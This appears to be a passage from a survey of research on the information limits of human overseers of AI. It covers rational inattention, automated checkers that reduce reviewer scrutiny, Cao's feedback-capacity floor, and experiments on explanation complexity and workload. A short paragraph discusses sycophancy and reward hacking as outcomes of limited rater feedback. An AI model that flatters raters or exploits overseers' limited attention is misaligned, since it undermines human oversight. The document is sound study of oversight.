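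Explanations of AI systems are much harder to study in this way, and none of the three approaches does so. Macdonald and colleagues count input features and test them on the network's own score. Rao leaves it to future research to find measures of complexity that fit human thinking. Gauderis and colleagues chose their upper limit partly to avoid needing people in the evaluation. A reviewer who takes in 200 bits in 20 seconds would need about three minutes for a 1,744-bit diagram at the same rate, but they might need far longer or recognise it at a glance, depending on how they encode it.

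## Mathematical models of an overseer with limited capacity

The minimum length of an explanation doesn't account for the limits of the person reading it. Economists and cognitive scientists have modeled those limits directly. In their models, a person has access to any piece of information but too little attention to examine all of it, and decides how much to examine before acting.

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, introduced to economics the idea that people act on observations received through a channel of finite capacity. This limit helps explain why prices and spending react slowly to news. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes two ways to express such a limit, as a maximum number of bits per unit of time or as a penalty per bit. The penalty represents the value of the same attention on the person's other tasks.

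### Paying for each bit

With a price per bit, the decision-maker chooses how to look and how to act so as to maximise

average payoff − c × I(X;Z)

Here X is the true state, Z is the decision and c is the amount deducted from the payoff for each bit of information. In the earlier example of the reviewer of overnight database migrations, suppose a right verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose also that half of the migrations are faulty and c = 0.5.

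An error rate of D then requires 1 − h(D) bits, by the rate-distortion formula for a yes-or-no verdict. Lowering D slightly takes log₂((1 − D)/D) bits per unit of error removed. The reviewer stops looking when those bits cost as much as the errors they prevent, which happens when

log₂((1 − D)/D) = 1/c

With c = 0.5 the right-hand side is 2, so (1 − D)/D is 4 and D is 20%. The reviewer takes in 0.28 bits per job and accepts being wrong one time in five, because greater accuracy isn't worth the effort. If the effort per bit halves to c = 0.25, the error rate falls to about 6%. The reviewer then takes in 0.68 bits per job and spends slightly more effort in total, because more bits are now worth taking in.

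At c = 0.5, the reviewer looks at the record only when between 20% and 80% of jobs are faulty. If only 5% are faulty, approving every job unread gives an error rate of 5%, which is below 20%, so the reviewer reads nothing.

In the model, bits measure information about the verdict, not the amount of text, and the person can gather them in any form they like. The reviewer with the 5,000-word log couldn't choose the form, and learned about seventy times as much about the verdict from 20 seconds with a good summary as from 20 seconds with the log. So no single value of c can describe the reviewer, because c depends at least as much on how the account is written as on who reads it, and a better summary lowers it.

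### Adding a machine's advice

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) adds a machine to the model of this decision-maker. In the migration example, the machine could be an automatic checker that examines only part of the evidence, such as the row counts. A job that fails the check is certainly faulty, but one that passes may still have a fault the checker can't detect. The reviewer sees the result, revises their belief and then decides how much further to look.

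In this example, c is still 0.5, half of the jobs are faulty, and the checker fails a third of all jobs, so three quarters of those it passes are sound. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues give the following results, with errors as shares of all jobs.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 86.7% |
| Faulty jobs approved | 10% | 12.2% |
| Sound jobs rejected | 10% | 1.1% |
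| Bits the reviewer takes in per job | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Overall accuracy rises, but so does the number of faulty jobs that get through. When the checker passes a job, the reviewer thinks it is probably sound and looks much less closely. The reviewer caught 80% of faulty jobs when working alone, but catches only 27% of the faulty jobs that the checker passes. The checker catches two thirds of the faults itself, which isn't quite enough to make up for the reviewer's reduced attention.

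Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers overall accuracy in their model. As the share of sound jobs rises, the reviewer's own accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, stays level and then rises back to 100%, forming a convex curve. The machine replaces the reviewer's initial belief with one of two possible beliefs whose average is the original, and on a convex curve the average of two points is never below the curve. The result also holds in their versions with a less reliable machine and with three states instead of two.

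The increase in approved faults is also general, occurring whenever the reviewer would do some inspection both without the checker and after it passes a job. If a pass makes the reviewer stop inspecting, the increase occurs only when sound jobs are scarce enough to begin with. A checker can't increase the number of faults missed by a reviewer who already approves everything unread.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The reviewer in the table weighs them equally. If the company instead considers an approved fault nineteen times as bad as a wrongful rejection, its average penalty per job rises from 2.0 with the reviewer alone to 2.33 with the checker. Installing the checker would then make the company worse off, even though the tool is accurate, unless the company also gave the reviewer a reason to share its priorities.

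The checker in that example saved the reviewer effort, but the opposite kind, which is always right when it clears a job but often raises false alarms, can create work. Suppose 5% of jobs are faulty and the checker raises an alarm on 10%, including all the faulty ones. Without it, a reviewer with c = 0.5 reads nothing and is right 95% of the time. With it, the reviewer investigates the jobs with alarms, takes in an average of 0.028 bits per job and is right 98% of the time.

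The same checker reduces the reviewer's effort when attention is less demanding. At c = 0.2, the reviewer was already looking at every job, and the checker lowers their average effort from 0.091 to 0.080 bits. Boyacı and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally for rare faults. The machine raises effort when attention is so demanding that the reviewer had stopped, or almost stopped, looking and an alarm makes looking worthwhile again.

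*Human and Machine* assumes that taking in the machine's input requires no attention, which is reasonable for a red or green light but not for several pages of reasons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) instead assumes that the reader needs attention to get information about the outcome from the machine's prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) considers a machine that gives a short list of likely answers, such as possible diagnoses. The list can save attention by narrowing the answers the person keeps in mind, though they may still find it worthwhile to check only some of them.

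### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, examine how far the reassuring result about accuracy extends. They measure the quality of the final decision and ignore the effort of making it, because a patient or customer is affected by the decision but not by the effort. They prove that with two possible states, advice never lowers this quality on average, whatever the payoffs and however many actions are available, but that with three states it can.

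Their example is a clinician deciding whether to treat. Treatment has a benefit of 3 for the 10% of patients with a severe condition and 1 for the 30% with a mild one, but a harm of 3 for the remaining 60%. Not treating has a benefit of 0. The model deducts about 0.69 for each bit of information the clinician takes in. Without AI, the clinician takes in about a third of a bit per patient, and the average benefit before this deduction is 0.364.

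Now suppose an AI system identifies every severe case without error. The clinician treats those patients, which gives an average benefit of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treating all the other patients would do harm, and finding the mild cases among them is no longer worth the effort, so the clinician stops investigating and treats none of them. The average benefit falls by 17.6%, but the clinician is still better off because they save more in effort than the patients lose in benefit.

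The loss came from investigations that the clinician no longer made. The AI system made no mistakes here, and neither did the clinician, given the effort that attention requires. An audit that compared only the AI system's answers with the truth would not detect this loss. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations log follow-up tests and record reviews alongside final decisions.

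They also find a smaller effect when the task is to sort cases into categories. If all categories matter equally, advice never hurts. But in an example with three important categories and one routine one, advice that made the routine category more likely drew attention away from telling the important ones apart. The average payoff fell by about 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567.

Wherever some advice does harm, Chen and colleagues construct a series of increasingly informative versions that first make decisions worse and then better. Making advice easier to interpret can also do harm. A clinician ignores advice that takes more effort to interpret than examining the case directly, and investigates as before. When the advice is easy to interpret, the clinician uses it and may stop investigating. An explanation that people understand more quickly could therefore lead to worse decisions if it replaces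 checks that would have found something the explanation leaves out.

Chen and colleagues show that advice can have this effect, but they don't estimate how often real advice does. The clinician in their model also reasons perfectly about probabilities, whereas real overreliance may come from misplaced trust. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on what people check as well as what they decide.

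### Do people pay by the bit?

All of these results assume a penalty on attention that depends on mutual information. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the cost of context sensitivity in decision making*, tested a version of this assumption in four experiments. In each, participants learned which key was best for each picture, then saw the pictures one at a time and pressed a key for each. The researchers estimated the mutual information between pictures and key presses, which is zero for someone who always presses the same key and 2 bits for someone who always presses the right one of four keys for four equally common pictures.

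| What the researchers varied | Participants analysed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pause between trials | 97 | 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds |
| Number of pictures | 99 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Number of pictures, up to a heavier load | 153 | 2, 6 or 7 |
| Largest reward for the right key | 119 | 0.025 or 2.5 US cents |

In the first three experiments, the right key earned a reward 75% of the time and any other key 25% of the time, and each test block lasted about three minutes. Someone who wants the most reward per minute should be less careful when the pauses are short, because thinking then takes up a larger share of the time available for further trials.

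As expected, participants used more bits when the pauses were longer, when there were more pictures and when the reward was larger. Response times rose roughly linearly with the number of bits, in keeping with Hick's law. Participants earned close to the maximum reward possible for the number of bits they used. But they consistently used fewer bits than would have earned them the most, even allowing for thinking time, so something other than time was discouraging them from using more.

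The researchers then compared a model without that extra effort, one in which the effort is proportional to the number of bits, and one in which it also grows with the square of that number. The second model, which rational inattention assumes, predicted behaviour far better than the first, but the third did better still in all four experiments. So each additional bit seems to take more effort than the last. A yes-or-no verdict needs less than one bit, so assuming constant effort per bit may be a tolerable approximation there, but it probably understates the effort of choosing among many options.

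Liu and colleagues registered their tests of behaviour in advance but chose the cost models afterwards. They also had to adjust their analysis of the fourth experiment. The smaller reward was so small that a participant who cared only about money should have ignored the pictures, but the actual participants did not ignore them. The researchers therefore assumed that being right in that condition felt worth 75% as much as the larger reward, a figure they chose because it fitted reasonably well.

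*An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports a related experiment in which 198 people chose a key for each of four pictures. Two of the pictures had the same best key, so that key was the best choice for anyone who didn't look at the picture. When the pauses were shorter, participants pressed it more often for the other two pictures, where it was wrong. A reviewer who approves nearly everything has a similar default, and the result suggests that time pressure would make them approve more of the jobs they should reject.

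Pressing keys for familiar pictures is very different from judging an AI system's work. According to Liu and colleagues, the cost in their experiments reflects how hard it is to memorise which key goes with which picture, whereas a reviewer has to understand new material. The experiments support the general form of the models but don't provide a value of c for people reading explanations.

### From values to judgement to feedback

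In models of rational inattention, people can acquire more information if the stakes justify it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, instead assumes the person's capacity is fixed and studies how well an AI system could learn from them. When developers train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, as they often do, information about what people want reaches the model only through the overseer's judgement.

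Cao describes the route as a chain, U → H → Y. U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgement they form and Y is the feedback they give, such as a rating. Everyone can also see some context S, such as the question that the model had to answer. The chain has two capacities. Cognitive capacity is the most information that H can contain about U, and articulation capacity is the most that Y can contain about H. By the data processing inequality,

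I(U;Y|S) ≤ C, where C is the smaller of the two capacities

Cao expects the cognitive stage to be the narrower one in most cases, but this depends on the form of the feedback. A person who can distinguish five or six levels of quality but has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can pass on at most 1 bit. A longer rating scale would let them pass on more, but it wouldn't help someone who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

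This limit on information implies a limit on performance. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and a different action suits each one. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and any other action has a loss of at least ε + Δ. The system has to choose an action based on the feedback, which amounts to guessing the target.

Fano's inequality gives the lowest possible rate of wrong guesses. Before the feedback, the uncertainty about the target is log₂ M bits. The feedback removes at most C of them. Now suppose someone who knew the target wanted to correct the system's guess. They would need at most 1 bit to tell it whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most log₂ M more to name the target. If the guess is wrong with probability P, then

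log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P × log₂ M

Solving for P and multiplying by the loss of a wrong guess gives Cao's floor:

average loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

If the right-hand side is negative, the lower bound is zero. With 1,024 targets, log₂ M is 10. Suppose each judgement conveys 3 bits, and the loss is 0 for a right action and 1 for a wrong one. The error rate is then at least 1 − (3 + 1)/10 = 60%. An error rate of 10% would be possible only if the person conveyed at least 8 bits per judgement.

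With an ordinary rating scale, the error rate would be well above 60%. Someone who picks one of eight ratings conveys at most 3 bits, and the system can make at most eight different guesses in response, so it would be wrong for at least 1,016 of the 1,024 targets, or 99.2% of the time. An error rate near 60% would require feedback that identifies the target exactly in about four cases out of ten and is nearly useless in the others.

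In other cases the floor is too low to matter. When there are only two targets, it is zero whatever the capacity, so it places no limit on how well a reviewer can choose between keeping and undoing a migration. It is also low when a wrong action may be only slightly wrong. Cao's example is ranking items, where the loss is the share of misordered pairs. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, which makes log₂ M about 21.8, but two orders may differ in only one pair out of 45. With 3 bits of feedback, the formula gives a floor of 1.8% misordered pairs. A smaller set of very different orders might give a higher floor.

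Cao pairs the floor with a ceiling on the loss, using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a trained system can do on new examples than on its training examples. The limit depends on how far training has moved the system from a starting point fixed in advance, divided by the number of examples. Cao shows that the capacity C also limits the average size of this movement, but that limit grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the division cancels the growth. The resulting bound is at least √(C/2), with C in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For 3 bits this is 1.02, but the loss can never exceed 1, so in this example the capacity gives a floor of 60% and no useful ceiling. A PAC-Bayes bound can still be informative if training moves the system much less than the capacity allows.

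### Whether more labels can cross the floor

The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula for the floor, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't get a system below it. This follows from the model's setup, in which each example has its own target and receives one piece of feedback, and the system has to choose an action from that feedback and the context.

If a thousand customers each want one of 1,024 products and each answer a single question with eight possible replies, their answers supply at most 3,000 bits, but identifying the products they want takes 10,000. Cao shows in one of the proofs that both the information supplied and the amount needed add up over customers. Earlier customers can teach the system how people tend to use the replies, but not what the next customer wants.

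Developers often want to learn one fixed target from many judgements, however. Suppose a company has one correct policy on which files an AI agent may delete, out of 1,024 candidates, and several people each answer a different question about it. If each answer carries up to 3 bits of new information, m answers carry up to 3m, and the floor becomes

1 − (3m + 1)/10

The minimum error probability is 60% for one answer, 30% for two and zero for three. A minimum of zero doesn't guarantee success. If each answer divides the remaining candidates into eight equal groups and picks one, three answers leave two candidates and a 50% chance of error. A fourth answer identifies the correct candidate. Collecting more answers therefore brings the error below the 60% minimum for a single answer without changing anyone's capacity.

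Even very poor labels can be combined into a reliable answer. A yes-or-no label that is right 60% of the time carries only about 0.03 bits of information when both answers are equally likely. But if 101 people label the same question with this accuracy and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

The mistakes have to be independent, and in oversight they often won't be. If all 101 people rely on the same summary, their labels together can't contain more information about the truth than the summary does, and they will probably all miss a fault that it leaves out. Likewise, someone who has formed a judgement H adds no information by repeating it a hundred times. Cao's conclusion is therefore right when the labels all pass through one shared bottleneck, but not when new labels bring new judgements about the same target. In the second case, asking different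 people different questions, or showing them different parts of the record, would add more information than collecting further ratings of the same text.

Cao also offers the model as a partial explanation of sycophancy, in which a language model tells people what they want to hear, and of reward hacking, in which a system earns high ratings without doing what the raters intended. On this account, once training has extracted all the useful information in the feedback, further training can only fit its quirks, such as raters' fondness for agreement. That is plausible, but a system could learn to flatter people long before that point, and the bounds don't show which has happened in any actual model.

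Using the floor in practice requires knowing C. Cao doesn't measure it for anyone, but lists measuring capacity as a priority for future work. The 3 bits in the example are close to the 2.5 bits per judgement that psychologists found for tones and similar stimuli, but Cao's capacity depends on the task and on which targets are likely, so the figure for tones may not carry over. Capacity may also vary within one person, since Liu and colleagues' participants used more bits when they had more time between trials or more money at stake. With 1,024 targets and one judgement each, the floor falls from 80% to 10% as the capacity per judgement rises from 1 bit to 8.

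## An experiment that set the number of bits in an explanation

Researchers can fix the number of bits in an explanation and see what people do with it, without having to measure a person's capacity, as Cao's floor requires. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tried this with simplified maps of an AI agent's goals in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They made maps at several levels of detail, then measured how well people understood them and how much effort people reported.

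### Goals drawn as a map

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an AI agent can be in, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. Developers use reward functions to steer many robots and to train language models on people's ratings. An overseer who knows the reward function can predict much of what the agent will try to do, but a full description of the function may be too long to take in.

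In one of the two tasks, the agent crosses a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. A full explanation lists all 25 rewards. A shorter one merges squares into regions and gives the average reward for each region. Sanneman and Shah had found in an earlier study that groupings made by hand balanced understanding and workload well. The new experiment used groupings generated automatically with the information bottleneck, a method Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999.

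Let X be a square picked at random, Y its reward and Z the region that contains it. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β × I(X;Z)

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the region gives about the reward. The second, complexity or rate, is the number of bits the region gives about which square it is. The constant β sets the penalty for each bit of complexity, so a higher β generally favours fewer, larger regions. It works like the constant c in rational inattention, except that the payoff here is itself measured in bits.

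Linguists use the same method to study vocabulary. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists applications to words for colours, grammatical person and tense. If a language has a word for crimson as well as red, its speakers can convey a shade more exactly, so its colour vocabulary is more complex. Colour vocabularies in many languages come close to the best trade-off the method allows, which gave Sanneman and colleagues some reason to hope that grouped explanations would suit people.

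### One grid at several rates

In the Manhattan grid version, one square has a reward of +1, and the reward falls by 1/3 with each step away from it, counting steps along rows and columns only. The farthest square is six steps away and has a reward of −1. The numbers of squares at distances zero to six are 1, 4, 6, 6, 5, 2 and 1.

A map with a single region shows the average reward, about 0.07, everywhere. It carries no bits, and its mean squared error, which Sanneman and colleagues use as their measure of distortion, is 0.231. Now split the grid into the 11 squares within two steps of the best one and the 14 squares beyond. The near region averages 0.52 and the far region −0.29. If every square is equally likely, a square's region conveys

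(11/25) × log₂(25/11) + (14/25) × log₂(25/14) = 0.99 bits

and the error falls to 0.073. This first bit removes more than two thirds of the error. Giving each of the seven reward levels its own region takes 2.54 bits and removes the rest.

| Map of the Manhattan grid | Bits about the square | Bits about the reward | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |
| Near and far regions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.073 |
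| Five vertical strips | 2.32 | 0.62 | 0.116 |
| Seven regions, one per reward level | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0 |

These figures are in bits per square. To learn the whole map, a reader has to learn which region each of the 25 squares is in, which takes about 25 bits for the near-and-far map and 63 for the exact one.

The objective penalises errors differently from the last column. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) points out that the information bottleneck is a kind of lossy compression with log loss as the distortion. Log loss is higher the less probable a reader thought the true outcome was, and it doesn't depend on how far apart two rewards are. Suppose the best square moves into the far region and the worst square into the near one. If each reward level counts as a separate outcome, both terms of the objective stay at 0.99 bits, but the squared error more than doubles, to 0.175. Sanneman and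 colleagues preferred squared error because some mistakes about a reward are worse than others.

When the reward follows exactly from the square, as it does here, the formula's two terms are equal for every map made of whole reward levels. Such a map's score is therefore (1 − β) times its number of bits, so the best map has all seven regions when β is below 1 and a single region when β is above 1. A solver can find maps in between only if the rewards are slightly blurred or the number of regions is limited.

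### Bad maps on purpose

Among the best maps, more complexity always comes with less distortion. If people understood the seven-region map better but found it more tiring, nobody could tell whether complexity or distortion caused each effect. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also used the method to find groupings that predict a square's column or row instead of its reward, then showed people the average reward in each group.

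The five vertical strips in the table are a map of this kind. They contain almost as many bits about the square as the exact map, but a reader learns less from them than from the near-and-far map, which has less than half the complexity. Strips and reward-based maps of similar complexity differ in distortion while the number of bits stays roughly fixed.

The second grid had a random reward in each square, so the rewards of neighbouring squares were unrelated. In the colour task, people saw 122 colours, and a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it, from 0 to 1. A second colour reward divided the blue scale into eight equal bins and gave them jumbled values, so two almost identical blues could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. The wrong target for colours was the amount of red. In a map with two regions chosen by redness, the regions' average blue values were 0.43 and 0.47, so people could learn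 practically nothing about the reward from it.

### What the participants did

Fifty-one people completed the grid task online and 47 completed the colour task. Sanneman and colleagues excluded six people from the grid task and two from the colour task for failed attention checks or incomplete answers, leaving 45 in each. Every participant saw two maps, one for each reward function in their task. Each map combined one of three targets with one of five levels of complexity, which ranged from one region to eight. The samples were large enough to guarantee only about three responses for each of the 15 combinations.

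Participants first ranked the squares or colours by importance. Each ranking implies a set of pairwise comparisons, such as "this square is worth more than that one". The score, called feature ranking, is the number of comparisons found in both the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

They then chose a path from start to goal that would collect as much reward as possible. This score is called best demonstration:

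1 − (reward of the best path − reward of the chosen path) / (reward of the best path − reward of the worst path)

If the best path earns 4, the worst earns −2 and the chosen one earns 1, the score is 0.5. Only shortest paths counted, and a 5×5 grid has only 70 between opposite corners, so a guess could score fairly well.

Participants rated their workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX), a 1988 questionnaire that asks about mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In this experiment, each question had 21 options.

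### Understanding followed distortion

Sanneman and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises.

| Reward function | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
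| Colours, continuous | −0.47 | not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, jumbled | −0.40 | not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

The correlation of −0.97 shows only that people can read such a map and that they miss real differences when the map hides them. The map stayed on the screen while participants ranked the squares, so someone who just copied its values would get a score that depended almost entirely on the map. Choosing a path is a better test because people have to use the rewards as well as read them.

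In the colour task, path scores were not significantly related to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues give two likely reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck even with a useless map, and the map was separate from the grid where they chose the path, whereas in the other task it lay over the grid. Participants in the colour task therefore had to match each square's colour to a region and look up its value before planning. People can evidently lose bits in that extra step, even when the explanation contains them.

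The results for workload are weaker, with a clear correlation in only one of the four cases, the random grid. For the two colour rewards, Sanneman and colleagues report p-values of 0.06 and 0.11. A p-value is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if no relation existed. With 45 people, an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.11 and 0.24 for correlations of that size, so the reported figures look one-sided.

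Sanneman and colleagues then pooled the data from the two reward functions in each task and fitted mixed-effects models, which allow for some people consistently giving higher scores than others. They found the expected link between workload and complexity in both tasks.

| | Grids | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion | 0.34 − 0.70 × distortion |
| Path score | 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion | 0.73 − 1.11 × distortion (p = 0.12) |
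| Workload | 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity | 156.2 + 39.4 × complexity |

All the grid slopes are significant at the 0.001 level, and the colour slopes for ranking and workload are significant at the 0.05 level. Applying the grid formulas to the maps worked out above illustrates the trade-off.

| Map of the Manhattan grid | Expected path score | Expected workload |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.51 | 80 |
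| Near and far regions | 0.86 | 113 |
| Five vertical strips | 0.77 | 158 |
| Seven regions | 1.02 | 165 |

The first bit raises the path score by 0.35 and workload by 33 points. The next 1.55 bits raise the score by only 0.16 and workload by another 52 points. The strips take nearly as much effort as the exact map, but people learn less from them than from the map with two regions. The study's most useful lesson for designers is probably that a long explanation can be both tiring and uninformative if it describes the wrong thing.

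### How much a workload score can show

The workload totals in the plots go above 300, which would fit the sum of six answers, each scored from 0 to 100. If so, 33.5 points per bit is about 5.6 points per question, or roughly one step on a 21-point scale, so an extra bit per square made the task feel slightly harder.

*NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025), an entry in a catalogue for researchers in human-robot interaction, rates the workload scale at 38% against guidelines for designing scales. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews problems with measuring mental workload this way. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports that researchers rarely run the scale as its designers intended. They often leave out the step in which people say which of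 the six sources contributed most to their workload. Sanneman and colleagues mention the six questions but not this step.

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a designer could start from the highest acceptable workload, find the complexity it allows, and then minimise distortion at that complexity. With a limit of 120 points, the grid formula allows 1.2 bits, but the colour formula starts at 156 points, so it allows no explanation. The gap between the two starting points is as large as the effect of 2.3 bits in the grid. Different people did the two tasks, but the kind of task and the way it displayed the map probably mattered as much as the number of bits, so a limit in bits from one display can't safely be applied to another.

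Complexity also doesn't depend on the shape of the regions. Five columns and five scattered sets of five squares both have a complexity of 2.32 bits, though most people would find the columns far easier to describe and remember. That might be why complexity predicted workload better in the random grid, where reward-based regions are scattered, than in the Manhattan grid, where they form bands around one square. But with 45 participants, correlations of 0.53 and 0.23 are too close to be sure they differ.

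The straight line may not hold at the low end either. The conference version, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2024), warns that simplifying an explanation too far might make it harder to interpret and so increase workload. There is some evidence that too little explanation is tiring. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people doing a task involving Bayesian optimisation, a method of finding good settings in few trials, reported less mental demand and effort once they had explanations. With explanations in the form of rules, for example, mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100. A person without an explanation has to work things out alone, so the first few bits may save more effort than they take to read.

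### No ceiling in sight

Understanding rose as distortion fell, and the experiment never reached a point where people couldn't absorb more. This isn't surprising, given how little information the maps held. The exact Manhattan map holds about 63 bits, which would take about six seconds to absorb at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second. Even 122 colours at 3 bits each come to 366 bits, or 37 seconds. Participants had no time limit, could keep looking at the map, and took an average of 19.5 minutes for the grid survey and 28 for the colour survey. A $20 bonus for the best performers also gave them a reason to look carefully.

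If people did have a ceiling in this range, extra complexity would eventually stop helping, or would lower their scores at the same distortion. The maps built from wrong targets could help test this, since they vary complexity and distortion separately. But the published models relate understanding only to distortion and workload only to complexity, so they can't detect such an effect.

Sanneman and colleagues calculated the bits on the map, but finding a ceiling also requires measuring the bits people use. *Suboptimal human decision making reflects efficient information* (Parker, 2025) applies the information bottleneck to people's inferences, measuring the mutual information between what people observe and what they conclude, and between their conclusions and the truth. For the grid, researchers could measure the mutual information between the map and the rewards participants believed each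 square had. They could then add squares or shorten the viewing time until this information stopped rising.

An overseer would face another difficulty before any question of capacity arose. Sanneman and colleagues knew the true reward of every square, so they could calculate each map's distortion exactly. If nobody has written down a trained system's goals, the person making the map doesn't know the true rewards and can't calculate the distortion.

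### Grouping when the explanation is gone

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication as of December 2026. The closest extension is *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), which tested whether people could apply what they had learned after the explanation disappeared. The 99 participants saw two examples of, say, a scented flower, each with reasons generated from logical rules. They then classified six new flowers without help, and did the same for mushrooms and cacti.

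Some participants received the full reasons, and others received versions that merged details with the same consequence ("water or mud" for a plant's habitat), dropped details that made no difference, or did both. Saribatur and colleagues don't count bits, but one of their examples shows how merging and dropping differ. Three flowers grow in water, mud and sand, and all three have spiky leaves. If the flowers are equally likely, naming the habitat takes 1.58 bits, and merging water with mud cuts this to 0.92 without losing anything that affects the scent. Dropping the spiky leaves shortens the text but removes no bits, because all three flowers have them.

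People who received merged details or both changes classified new cases more accurately than those who received the full reasons. The overall difference in accuracy between the four groups was only just significant (p = 0.049), while reported confidence didn't differ significantly. People who received both changes also answered faster than those with the full reasons or merging alone. Dropping details alone didn't significantly improve accuracy, but that group had only 15 people, compared with 44 in the group with both changes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

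The test still used small sets of rules with known answers, but unlike copying values from a visible map, it required people to remember and use an explanation. Shortening an explanation by dropping whatever never varies can remove a condition that matters in other cases. The original rule requires spikes, which made no difference here only because every flower in the set had them. If every migration in a sample had a working backup, the same procedure could leave backups out of the explanation, and a reviewer who learned from it wouldn't know to check whether a later migration had one.

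## Experiments on the size of rule lists and simple models

Years before anyone tested people on reward maps, researchers varied explanations by quantities easier to count than bits, such as lines, terms and features. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) examined which kinds of added complexity make a list of rules harder to use. Much the same team extended the work with new tasks a year later in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

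### Rules for feeding aliens

Both studies used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. To use one, a reader looks for the rule that fits the case. A short one in the style of the experiments might be:

- coughing or checking the news → windy
- weekend and windy → fruit and grains
- snowing or tired → vegetables or spices

Suppose it is the weekend, an alien is coughing, and a system recommends strawberries and rice. Under the first rule the alien is "windy", and under the second a windy alien should get fruit and grains, so the recommendation fits. The experiment used aliens so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew about food, and every question had a new alien with new rules. A parallel version used symptoms and drugs. Because the researchers wrote the rules, the explanations were guaranteed to be faithful, and any information lost had to be lost in the reader's understanding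 of them.

The team ran three experiments in each version. One varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each recommendation from 2 to 5. In another, the team varied the number of invented concepts like "windy" from 1 to 5, and either named each concept or wrote out its meaning wherever it applied. The last varied how often the same conditions appeared in the list.

Narayanan and colleagues asked people only whether a recommendation agreed with the rules, a task they call verification. Lage and colleagues also asked people to work out a recommendation themselves (simulation) and to judge whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation agreed with the rules (counterfactual reasoning). Narayanan's team recruited 600 people online and analysed answers from 452, and Lage's team recruited 900 and analysed answers from 367. Most of the people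 excluded had failed the practice questions.

### Slower, but not much less accurate

The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, food / medicine | Lage and colleagues, food / medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
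| One more invented concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Naming concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

Invented concepts took the most time in both studies. Repeated conditions took little time, and their effect was not significant in the later study. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of decision sets had worked hard to reduce such overlap, and might do better to limit length and new concepts.

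Satisfaction fell as the lists grew. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered people's rating by almost 0.2 points out of ten. In the 2019 study, people rated the task about 0.4 points harder on a five-point scale with 10 lines than with 2. But online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so their ratings may reflect the time taken as much as the explanation. People also don't always prefer short rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports a crowdsourcing experiment on rules learned from data. Judges never found longer rules significantly less plausible, and on two datasets they found them more plausible.

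Narayanan and colleagues say that the changes had little effect on accuracy. However, their coefficients seem to be changes in probability, since no other reading fits the p-values. If so, each extra line reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points in the food version and 1.7 in the medicine version, or 9 to 14 points for eight extra lines, which would matter to an overseer. Lage and colleagues did not confirm this drop. They estimated that an extra line slightly raised accuracy, and no change to the explanation had a significant effect on it. Narayanan and colleagues had also found weak evidence that extra concepts raised accuracy, perhaps by making people concentrate, but the later study did not find this effect.

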